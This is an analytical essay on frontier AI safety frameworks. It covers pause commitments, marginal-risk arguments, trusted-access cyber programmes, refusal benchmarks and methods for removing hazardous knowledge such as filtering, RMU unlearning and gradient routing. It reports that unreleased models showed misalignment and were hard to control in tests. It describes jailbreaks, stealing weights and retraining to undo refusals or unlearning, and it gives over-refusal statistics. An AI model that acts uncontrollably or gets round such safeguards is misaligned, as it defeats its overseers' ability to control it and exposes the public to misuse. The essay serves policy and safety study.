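The events of August 2026 offer limited evidence that a leading AI company can pause briefly and stay competitive. OpenAI paused some of its work, at what it called great cost, and still released one of the most capable models on the market. Its example did not persuade Anthropic, its main competitor, to pause too. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said in its risk report that no pause would be necessary if it followed the safeguards described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

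A pause of a few weeks to finish known safeguards is far easier than an open-ended pause to develop safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build. Anthropic feared an open-ended pause, citing a RAND report that calls the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, took a more hopeful view of OpenAI's decision. According to Axios, she argued that a pause should last as long as it takes to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than for a fixed period.

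### Do costly triggers discourage honest findings?

Anthropic had another reason for the change. If a company must stop work when it announces that a model has crossed a threshold, its staff have a strong incentive to find that the model has not crossed it. The evidence is usually ambiguous, so they can keep looking for a reassuring interpretation without lying. A company that can announce the same finding and continue working has less to lose by being frank.

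Anthropic made a decision two weeks before the rewrite that shows how this might happen. The old policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but admitted that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. When it had been similarly unsure whether Opus 4 crossed a weapons threshold, it had treated the model as if it did.

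Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than its predecessor. It therefore did much of what crossing the threshold would have required, without declaring that the model had crossed it. The case shows how much room a company has to choose its conclusion when the tests are inconclusive. There is no evidence here that fear of the consequences influenced the finding, and the required response was fairly easy because the necessary security was already in place. The room to choose would matter more if the consequence were a pause.

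Removing the consequence is also risky, because an honest finding of high risk is of limited use if the company doesn't have to act on it. Williams and Freund expect that a company would cause less alarm by admitting to unacceptable risk in a report while defending the release than by breaking a promise to pause. A less drastic solution would be to require little of companies at the early triggers, so that they have little reason to avoid them, and keep the most demanding response for stronger evidence.

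### Is a promise worth anything if the company can withdraw it?

Critics can object that a promise to pause matters only when a company has a lot to lose by pausing. If the company drops the promise once it foresees a large loss, the promise never bound it, and the company's remaining commitments deserve less trust.

Anthropic's promise was always conditional. The 2023 policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent catastrophe. Anthropic later added a footnote that widened the exception, so that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. These conditions are a weak defence of Anthropic, because few people noticed the footnote. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

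Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the new policy more favourably than they had at first. They thought that if Anthropic had kept its promise, it would have either fallen behind or used the exception when the time came. Relying on the exception would have tempted the company to understate the risk it was adding. Dropping the promise openly and publishing more about the risks seemed better to them than either. Their argument is convincing if Anthropic was never going to pause, as they already suspected, but less so if public pressure might have made the company keep its word.

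Anthropic credits the old policy with making it build the classifiers and security it applied to Opus 4, which it describes as feasible at reasonable cost. The promise apparently changed the company's behaviour while the burden of keeping it was moderate, and Anthropic withdrew it when that burden looked likely to become very heavy. If other safety frameworks work the same way, they will be least reliable for the most dangerous models.

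OpenAI's framework has a similar weakness, because the leadership that would have to order a halt can also change the framework.

### How can a company justify a release when total risk is high?

Both companies allow themselves to consider marginal risk, which is only the risk their own model adds. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack in a given year is 1% with no highly capable model available, 5% with one poorly protected model on the market, and 5.2% with two.

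Releasing the second model would raise the total risk only from 5% to 5.2%, since an attacker who cannot use it will probably use the first model instead. The company deciding whether to release it might find a total risk of 5.2% appalling, but 5% would remain even if it held the model back. The benefits of release might outweigh the added 0.2 percentage points, especially if the model helps defenders.

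Once both models are available, the first company can reason the same way, because withdrawing its own model would lower the risk by only 0.2 points. Each company counts 0.2 points as its own contribution, or 0.4 between them, but withdrawing both models would lower the risk by 4.2 points, back to 1%. Judging each release by the risk it adds can therefore justify every release and still lead to a total risk that nobody would have accepted.

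The companies have put conditions on this argument. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a competitor has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It must also judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The last condition limits each reduction, but if two companies repeatedly adjusted to each other, both could still end up with much weaker safeguards.

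Anthropic relies more on disclosure and approval. If it believes the risk from the whole industry is high and uses marginal risk to justify continuing, it must compare its models and protections with those of its competitors. It must also explain the benefits of going ahead and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the trust must both approve the risk report. These requirements are useful because the marginal risk argument depends on facts about competitors, which a company is tempted to interpret in its own favour.

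Marginal reasoning, which judges a model by the risk it adds beyond what existing models already pose, is weakest for the most capable model in the world because attackers have no comparable alternative. Its developer might still argue that a competitor will catch up within months. That argument relies on a forecast instead of existing risk, and the forecast is more likely to come true if the developer's own release encourages competitors to hurry.

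### Models that may never be released

Mills (2026), drawing on more than two dozen sources, reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November 2026 many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The sources said these models were far more capable than the public ones and, in some internal tests, difficult or even impossible to control.

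The reporting does not include the share of staff who hold this view, and people outside the companies cannot examine the models. Still, employees see evidence that the public does not, and they take a risk by speaking up. The claim also fits what the companies had already disclosed. In August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios, and Anthropic said it had no plan to release a stronger model it was using internally.

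*Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can* (Faisal, 2026) reports that staff were discussing three options: keeping future models for internal use, selling narrower products with limited outside access, and ending the training of more powerful models. Mills reports that some insiders consider the problem fixable. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

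Anthropic is right about that. Restricting a model to internal use keeps customers from misusing it, but the model can still misbehave or be stolen. It could also speed up the company's research, leading to even more capable models sooner, while outsiders have no chance to examine it.

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed. OpenAI applies its framework to agents used only internally if they substantially advance the state of the art, but it promises to publish results only for "major deployments". It does not specify whether a model used only internally could count as one.

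## How can a capability be withheld from some users and left to others?

A developer can withhold a model from everyone outside the company by not releasing it, but most restrictions are narrower. The developer releases the model and blocks its most dangerous capabilities for the general public, but leaves them available to a smaller group, such as security teams. The model still has these capabilities, so anyone who gets past the block can use them.

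| Measure | What it stops | Who bears the cost | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Harmful requests from ordinary users | Anyone whose legitimate request looks harmful | The model judging requests correctly, even when users disguise them |
| Stricter refusal for risky accounts | Dual-use help for people who have already raised suspicion | Legitimate users whose work looks suspicious | Identifying the right accounts |
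| Trusted access | Use of dangerous abilities by strangers | People who fail the vetting or have to wait for it | Honest applicants and secure accounts |
| Staged release | Misuse in the first weeks or months | Users in the later stages | Defenders using the time well |
| Keeping the model internal | Misuse by customers | Everyone outside, including defenders | Security against theft, and control over staff and the model itself |

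### Training a model to refuse

Developers train a model on examples of requests and suitable responses. The response may be a flat refusal or an answer that leaves out the dangerous part. OpenAI also trained Astra against other AI models that write jailbreaks, so that it would learn to resist such attacks.

In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra had a refusal rate of 91.5%, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was tested without the classifiers that normally surround it, so a real attacker would face more obstacles. The comparison also favours Astra, because the attacking models wrote their prompts to beat earlier GPT models. In the same set of tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, which is far from its behaviour in ordinary use. Still, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra has probably learned to do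 more than recognise familiar tricks.

A refusal rate cannot show whether a model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI says the high scores of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same family, may partly reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too.

In SecureBio's test of its biological safeguards, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, it wrongly allowed about half as many requests but refused almost five times as many benign ones. A laboratory that sent 1,000 requests like SecureBio's benign ones would get 47 refusals from Astra and 10 from GPT-5.6 Sol.

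Astra may not have given out dangerous information each time it failed to refuse one of the other 17.1% of requests. SecureBio decided which requests belonged in the "refuse" group, and OpenAI's policy may allow some of them. SecureBio has also noted that answers other than refusals can vary considerably in risk. The needless refusals that biologists face are easier to interpret, and OpenAI also found slightly more of them than before when it tested the model without its outer safeguards. Across all topics, however, OpenAI found that Astra refuses harmless requests less often than its predecessors.

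### Stricter refusal for risky accounts

OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter boundary that the company can switch on when it wants more caution. In cybersecurity, this boundary rules out most of the dual-use help that the standard policy allows. OpenAI applies it to accounts that it assesses as higher risk, so Astra may refuse a request from one user that it would answer for another.

This is a milder response to suspicion than a ban, and it doesn't affect other users. But the signs OpenAI looks for include repeated attempts to chain exploits together and large-scale searches for vulnerabilities, which many security researchers also do as part of their job. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool". Attackers can also try to start again with a new account.

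Restricting an account works less well when many people share it. A company that builds a product on Astra may send requests from thousands of customers, and one customer could cause all the others to be restricted. OpenAI therefore lets companies attach an identifier to each customer's requests, so that it can restrict that customer alone.

### What trusted access switches on

Many cyber defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI responded with a trusted access programme called Daybreak, which has two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Daybreak Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but left the refusals trained into the model. Daybreak Red gives access to separate models, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built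 on GPT-5.6 Sol and trained to refuse less and to do some specialised tasks better.

OpenAI later tested how often Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol completed security tasks with and without Blue access:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming, meaning simulated attacks | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

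With standard access, Astra completes fewer of these tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, although it is much better at writing exploits. Its standard figures therefore reflect the restrictions almost entirely, rather than its skill. Astra has the same ability in both columns, but OpenAI allows or blocks its use depending on who the user is. OpenAI notes that the exploit benchmark results in its September announcement reflect Blue access, so most customers cannot use the model at that level.

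In a separate test, by contrast, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of what OpenAI's system card calls "arbitrary cyber requests", even with Blue access. The phrase is misleading, because the announcement of Daybreak's two tiers describes them as advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a computer. One was for a tool that gets past a Mac's password protection and decrypts the browser's cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% of the requests with Blue access, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% with Red access.

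Most of that gap probably comes from refusals, since GPT-5.6-Cyber is built on GPT-5.6 Sol. Likewise, Astra's 3.5% is good evidence that Blue access has limits, but not that Astra lacks the ability. Someone who trained the refusals out of a stolen copy could expect a much higher figure.

These tests don't measure whether the help goes to the right people. A criminal using a defender's stolen login would get the same 92%, and the model can't reliably check that a system's owner has agreed to a simulated attack. OpenAI counts compromised accounts among the threats it plans for. From September 2026 it required individual Daybreak accounts to use hardware security keys, physical devices that make a stolen password useless by itself.

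### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic gives the two levels of access different names. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it launched together in June 2026, are the same underlying model. Anthropic made Fable available to everyone and gave Mythos, with the cyber safeguards lifted, to the members of Project Glasswing, the group of defenders and infrastructure companies that already had Mythos Preview.

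When Fable's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. Anthropic argued that an answer from a capable older model is much better than a refusal, which is plainly right for ordinary users. The arrangement also withholds only the difference in ability between the two models, so it is as safe as the older model and its own safeguards.

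Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch to Opus 4.8. That figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks, and it is an average over users who were affected very differently. A novelist might never notice the classifiers, but at first they would have moved a biologist from the stronger model to Opus 4.8 for most professional questions.

A developer can also lift the safeguards one field at a time. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry blocks but with the cyber blocks in place. This seems better than a single "trusted" status, because having a good reason to test a bank's defences doesn't give someone a reason to need help with viruses. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations to one verification programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences.

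The weakness of the design is that anyone who defeats Fable's safeguards has something close to Mythos. Before the launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of forbidden request, and found none. AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Three days after the launch, the American government imposed export controls on both models because of a jailbreak technique. When the models returned on 1 July, Fable had a new classifier that blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

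### Who gets through the vetting?

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the rules for security professionals as of October 2026. All three tiers include recent Mythos models.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
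| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but longer at present |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, it must show that its work includes attacking systems with permission, for example with professional certifications, published research or a redacted test report. It must also attest to background checks and to controls on its devices and network. Anthropic and the American government jointly review applications for the highest tier.

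These checks are good at establishing who applicants are and whether they do security work, but they are much weaker evidence of what applicants will do with the model. The biological cases in Anthropic's September misuse report all involved working scientists, whose credentials would have helped them pass such a check. Monitoring therefore has to continue after approval, and Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data.

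AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. It calls the system "capability-blind at first contact" and "identity-aware after verification". For that researcher the vetting cost a few hours. Others face a longer wait or cannot apply at all:

- **Independent researchers** can get only Defense Access, however skilled they are. They can check whether a flaw is real, but exploit development belongs to a tier for organisations.
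- **Small and new firms** without a recognised accreditation need a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers for Red Team Access. They also need one of Anthropic's enterprise or developer accounts.
- **Organisations without a security team** often hire outside testers. The testing firm then has to apply, and it needs a second approval before it can use the programme for clients.
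- **People in some countries** may be excluded whatever their qualifications. OpenAI restricts access in "high-risk jurisdictions". The June export controls covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Zieminski (2026), and in July Mythos 5 came back only for approved American organisations.

Exclusion matters more for a hospital or water company running software that nobody else uses than for organizations running widely used software. When a company fixes its browser, users everywhere get the fix, but approved defenders elsewhere are unlikely to examine software that only one organization uses.

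In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security practitioner Helton compares the vetting to banks' customer checks and wonders whether Anthropic wants to prevent attacks or to protect itself from liability for them, though it could well want both. The comparison is useful mainly for drawing attention to people whose work is legitimate but unusual, who have to keep explaining themselves under either system.

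### Does a head start for defenders reduce harm?

The argument for giving defenders access first is that they can find and fix flaws before attackers have a comparable model to search for the same ones. OpenAI makes this argument for Daybreak, warning that defenders have "a narrowing window to prepare".

A staged release is one way to create the head start. OpenAI planned to extend Astra's advanced cyber abilities from a first small group of testers to Daybreak Blue. Anthropic went from a handpicked group in April 2026 to a programme that, by October, let individuals with a photo ID apply for a Mythos model. A developer can also use a model internally before releasing it to anyone, but defenders outside the company gain nothing from this unless the developer looks for flaws on their behalf.

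OpenAI has done some of that work. It used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in Chrome's V8 that together allowed an escape from one of its protective layers, and reported them to Google, which issued a fix. It also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker higher privileges. In August it was still working with others to disclose and repair them.

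Project Glasswing has found flaws on a much larger scale, and its record supports both sides. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. Supporters can argue that attackers can no longer use those 217 flaws against updated software, and that maintainers now know about thousands more. Critics can point out that only about 4% of these flaws had a recorded fix roughly seven months after the project began. The true share may be higher, because a maintainer can fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger.

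The benefit of giving defenders early access depends heavily on the share of flaws that maintainers fix. Suppose a model could find 1,000 flaws in widely used software, and defenders with early access find 800 of them. If maintainers fix 4% of those, or 32, attackers who later get the same model can still find 968. If defenders found all 1,000, the same fix rate would still leave 960. If maintainers instead fixed three-quarters of the original 800, attackers would have 400 left.

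Anthropic seems to have reached a similar view of where the problem lies. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for open-source security, including work on patching. SecurityWeek reports that this follows $4 million in donations and other support through Glasswing, and that some grants will go to methods meant to resist whole classes of attack. Those methods could be especially valuable because they would also protect against undiscovered flaws.

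A fix also has to reach the people who use the software. An attacker with a comparable model could study the published fix, much as Astra could on ExploitBench, and attack everyone who has not installed it. A head start therefore helps most with products such as browsers, which usually update themselves within days, and much less with industrial equipment that its owners rarely switch off.

The developer does not fully control how long the head start lasts, as the contractors' unauthorised access to Mythos Preview showed. A competitor can also end the head start by releasing an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

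Glasswing's record is better evidence that early access speeds up the search for flaws than that it has reduced harm so far. Early access still compares well with releasing the unrestricted model to everyone at once, which would have left maintainers with the same backlog and given attackers the model too. But approving more defenders mostly adds reports, and many maintainers already have more than they can handle.

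## Can a dangerous capability be removed from the model itself?

Refusals, classifiers and trusted access offer little protection once someone has downloaded or stolen a model's weights. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its models openly, argues in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that suppressing knowledge is plausibly effective only when users must go through an interface the developer monitors.

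Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model through data filtering, unlearning, or a newer approach that concentrates the knowledge during training in a part of the model they can later delete.

### Leaving the material out of training

Training data runs to hundreds of millions of documents, so a filter has to use little computation on each one. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage filter for biology. A language model compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological weapons. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training set. The rest went to a small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, which estimated how likely each one was to contain unwanted material. The filter dropped documents that scored above a chosen cut-off.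 A news story about a hospital outbreak might contain two listed terms and still pass the classifier, while a paper on reconstructing viruses probably would not. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights). They trained one on all the data. For another, they filtered the data with only the word list, without the second check by the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the documents from the main phase of training.

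The team tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions, but a model could score 46% by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer without seeing the question, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that harder version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated knowledge.

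Anthropic tried something similar in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which compared six ways of spotting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In early tests on artificial documents, asking a large Claude model about each document worked best, but doing this for the whole training set would have cost too much. A much smaller model did nearly as well. The team then combined the two, using the large model to check what the small one had flagged. Filtering the training data this way slightly *increased* the trained model's score on weapons questions. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

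Filtering with the small model alone worked better, cutting accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8% with no significant loss in other subjects. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the unfiltered model's margin above chance (2.9 of 8.7 points). That margin was so small that the result is weak evidence about how the filter would perform on a model that scores much higher.

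When a long, harmless article contains one hazardous paragraph, a filter that works on whole documents must either discard the article or keep the hazardous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens (words or parts of words) from the training data. They tried to remove medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping the rest of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering whole documents had a weaker effect, with an equivalent figure of about one-thirtieth. Token filtering also made the model slightly worse at the rest of biology.

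Rathi and Radford found that a model can still learn to refuse medical questions after token filtering has removed medical content from its training data. Some researchers had worried that a model must know about a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. A model trained with whole documents filtered out did worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

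### Making a finished model forget

Unlearning is attractive because a developer can apply it after testing has found a problem. Much of the research uses WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) released the questions along with an unlearning method. The questions, which cost more than $200,000 to write, ask about knowledge close to the hazardous kind so that publishing them would not help an attacker. The first release had 4,157 questions, and the version described in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) has about 3,700.

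The method is now known as RMU, for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. It changes the model's *activations*, the numbers that a layer of the network produces as it reads a piece of text. Training adjusts the weights to make the following total, called the loss, as small as possible:

loss = forget term + α × retain term

- forget term: the average of ‖new(x) − c·u‖² over hazardous texts x
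- retain term: the average of ‖new(x) − old(x)‖² over ordinary texts x

In the formula, new(x) stands for the activations of the model being changed, and old(x) for those of an untouched copy. u is a random direction, c sets how far to push the activations along it, and ‖ ‖² is a squared distance. Suppose a layer has only two activations, which are (3, 1) for a hazardous sentence, and c·u is (0, 5). The forget term for that sentence starts at (3 − 0)² + (1 − 5)² = 25. As training drives this term towards zero, the later layers receive much the same meaningless numbers for every hazardous text. The retain term starts at zero and grows if training changes the activations for ordinary text. Setting α too high leaves the hazardous knowledge in place, while setting it too low damages the model's other abilities.

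In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues called the method CUT and pushed activations towards those of a "novice" instead of in a random direction. On a model with 7 billion parameters, CUT lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the score expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell from 58.5% to 57.0%. It fell further on a model with 34 billion parameters, from 72.9% to 69.0%. More seriously, the average masks sharp drops in introductory virology and computer security, the subjects nearest to the ones the team wanted to remove.

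Li and colleagues took it as a good sign that they could not find the missing knowledge in the model's activations and that an automated jailbreak failed on the prompts they tried. Later work has been much less encouraging. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that very little further training on unrelated material restored most of what RMU had suppressed. It cites the conclusion that unlearning, like refusal training, mainly hides knowledge. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known methods and found that none prevented a model from relearning the material.

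*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compared twelve methods for removing knowledge from a model. In the main test, on a model with 8 billion parameters, three methods changed almost nothing and four severely damaged the model's general ability. The other five left a working model that had lost some hazardous knowledge, but modest further training raised its accuracy on that knowledge by 6 to 30 percentage points. The model treated with RMU regained 27 points, about everything it had lost, by a rough calculation from the paper's figures. RMU also reduced the model's accuracy in neighbouring subjects by 28%.

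Newer methods slow the recovery. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) started with an unlearned model that answered 26% of the biology questions correctly. A small amount of retraining raised its score to 63% without the researchers' added protection and to 36% with it. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also report less recovery, the former with a small loss of general ability. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes an attempt to make the parts of a network that would learn the forbidden subject respond less to training. However, the retraining in the first study used only 60 examples, and a determined attacker would use far more.

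Unlearning is more useful to a developer who keeps the model's weights private. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that no method it tested withstood further training, but repeating the unlearning afterward restored part of the effect with little compute. A company that lets customers train its model through an online service could repeat the unlearning after each training run.

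### Confining the knowledge to a removable part

When a model trains on a piece of text, the software calculates how to change each weight so that the model predicts that text better. These changes make up the *gradient*. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to block some of these changes depending on the text's subject, so that text about a chosen subject trains only a chosen part of the network.

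In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a refined version to remove biology knowledge from a small model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology, and articles labelled as biology changed only those reserved weights. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. They trained the whole network as usual on the remaining articles. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero, which removed the knowledge stored in them.

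This approach tolerates labelling mistakes well, which are a filter's main weakness. Shilov and colleagues note that the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98% of its targets only if more than half of what it flagged was harmless. A model learns as much from a hazardous document that a filter misses as it would with no filter. With routing, the model already handles the subject in the reserved weights, so most of what it learns from unlabelled documents goes there too. In a test with English and Spanish stories, a model was trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the team deleted the reserved weights, it knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from one million tokens.

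*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds four small modules to each layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The developer can switch each subject's modules on or off, so one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. Filtering would need a separate run for each version. GRAM would suit trusted access, because a vetted virologist could use a version with the virology modules while everyone else used one without them. A jailbreak could not bring back modules that are not running.

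When the team labelled only half the training data, GRAM again removed knowledge more thoroughly than filtering did. With its modules off, the model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for a filtered model. Roland and colleagues found that this gap widens as models grow. Much of what a small model learns from a virology paper is just how English works, which helps explain why even GRAM's figure is as high as 60%.

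The table compares the costs. The studies used different models and subjects, so it gives only a rough ranking.

| Method | Largest model tested | Cost to general ability | Resistance to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion parameters | None found in unrelated subjects | Over ten times that of the best methods applied after training |
| Token filtering (Rathi and Radford) | 1.8 billion | Slightly weaker biology | 13 times that of RMU |
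| CUT, the first version of RMU (Li and colleagues) | 34 billion | 1.5 to 3.9 points on MMLU, and much more in neighbouring subjects | Later studies of RMU found little |
| Reserved weights (Shilov and colleagues) | 0.25 billion | About 6% more computation for the same general knowledge | 7 times that of RMU |
| GRAM (Roland and colleagues) | 5 billion | Little loss, but up to 10% more active parameters in the layers it extends | About the same as filtering |

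All of these models are far smaller than the best commercial ones. Roland and colleagues also do not know whether later training, which turns a raw model into an assistant, would weaken the separation between modules.

### Is the knowledge gone or only hidden?

A low score on hazardous questions doesn't show that a capability has been removed, because a model that has only learned to answer badly would get the same score. Researchers therefore train the model further on the removed subject and measure how fast its knowledge returns. Because any model can learn virology through training, the useful comparison is with a model that never saw the material. If the treated model learns the subject much faster than that model, it still had the knowledge.

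By this test, filtering removes a capability, while RMU only hides it. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model treated with RMU returned to its original level after training on 13 million tokens of biology. The filtered models took 85 to 92 million, and the model with deleted weights took 92 million. Filtering's advantage varies a good deal, however. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing ordinary document filtering of medicine took only one and a half times as much training as undoing RMU. Medicine turns up in all kinds of documents, so a document filter probably misses more of it.

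Slow relearning can also mean that the removal method damaged the whole model. Ataee and Triantafillou found that models wrecked in this way regained almost nothing when retrained, because they no longer worked. Testers therefore have to check general ability at the same time, and test neighbouring subjects separately because an average hides the damage there.

O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than any earlier study they compared, and the models still showed substantial resistance. They admit that this is not much text in absolute terms. The retraining took less than a day on two chips, and anyone able to do that could train for longer. They think an attacker would find it harder to collect good material, given what it cost to assemble WMDP, but nobody has measured how much that would slow a real attacker.

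The other important test is to put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and asked them with and without the paper's abstract. The filtered models did well with the abstract, because they lacked the facts but could still use them when given. The team also tried *circuit breaking*, which trains a finished model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal processing. This stopped the model from using the abstract, but by itself it was quickly undone by retraining, even on harmless text. Filtering and circuit breaking worked best together, but no combination withstood both retraining and supplied information.

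O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it without a model. This is true of a single fact in a single paper, but less so when a capable agent with web access can find and combine dozens of papers that a novice would not know to look for. Because a filtered model can still use papers it is given, a developer that keeps its weights private can give the model a database of sensitive papers only when a vetted user is asking.

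### Facts are easier to remove than skills

Filtering works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training text. A model is unlikely to guess an obscure laboratory detail it has never read. O'Brien and colleagues contrast such knowledge with tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, which need no special knowledge. Other teams that filtered out toxic text sometimes got models that were easier to manipulate.

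Hacking ability is harder to remove by filtering training data. A developer could filter out articles about known attacks, but a model that can read code, follow how a program uses memory and find its own mistakes can work out many attacks for itself. Mythos Preview's hacking ability grew out of those skills, which programmers pay for, so there is no separate body of text to remove.

Evidence that a method removes "cybersecurity" needs careful reading. WMDP mostly tests knowledge of concepts and tools, and a capable agent that had forgotten how a tool works could read the manual. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from research papers, while the main network learned from ordinary program code. Switching off the module makes the model worse at predicting security papers, but the experiment did not test whether the model also gets worse at writing exploits. Roland and colleagues accept that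 clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

Removing dangerous biological knowledge from a model should help most against a novice who wants to make a known agent and needs specific details. It would probably do less to limit the expert judgement described in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, because that judgement draws on wide reading and general reasoning. Even troubleshooting an experiment depends partly on ordinary laboratory knowledge that no developer would want to delete.

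### Deciding whether to publish the weights

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained private copies to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. This test was far more demanding than a set of multiple-choice questions, and because the biology version could browse the web, it also covered information that the model could look up.

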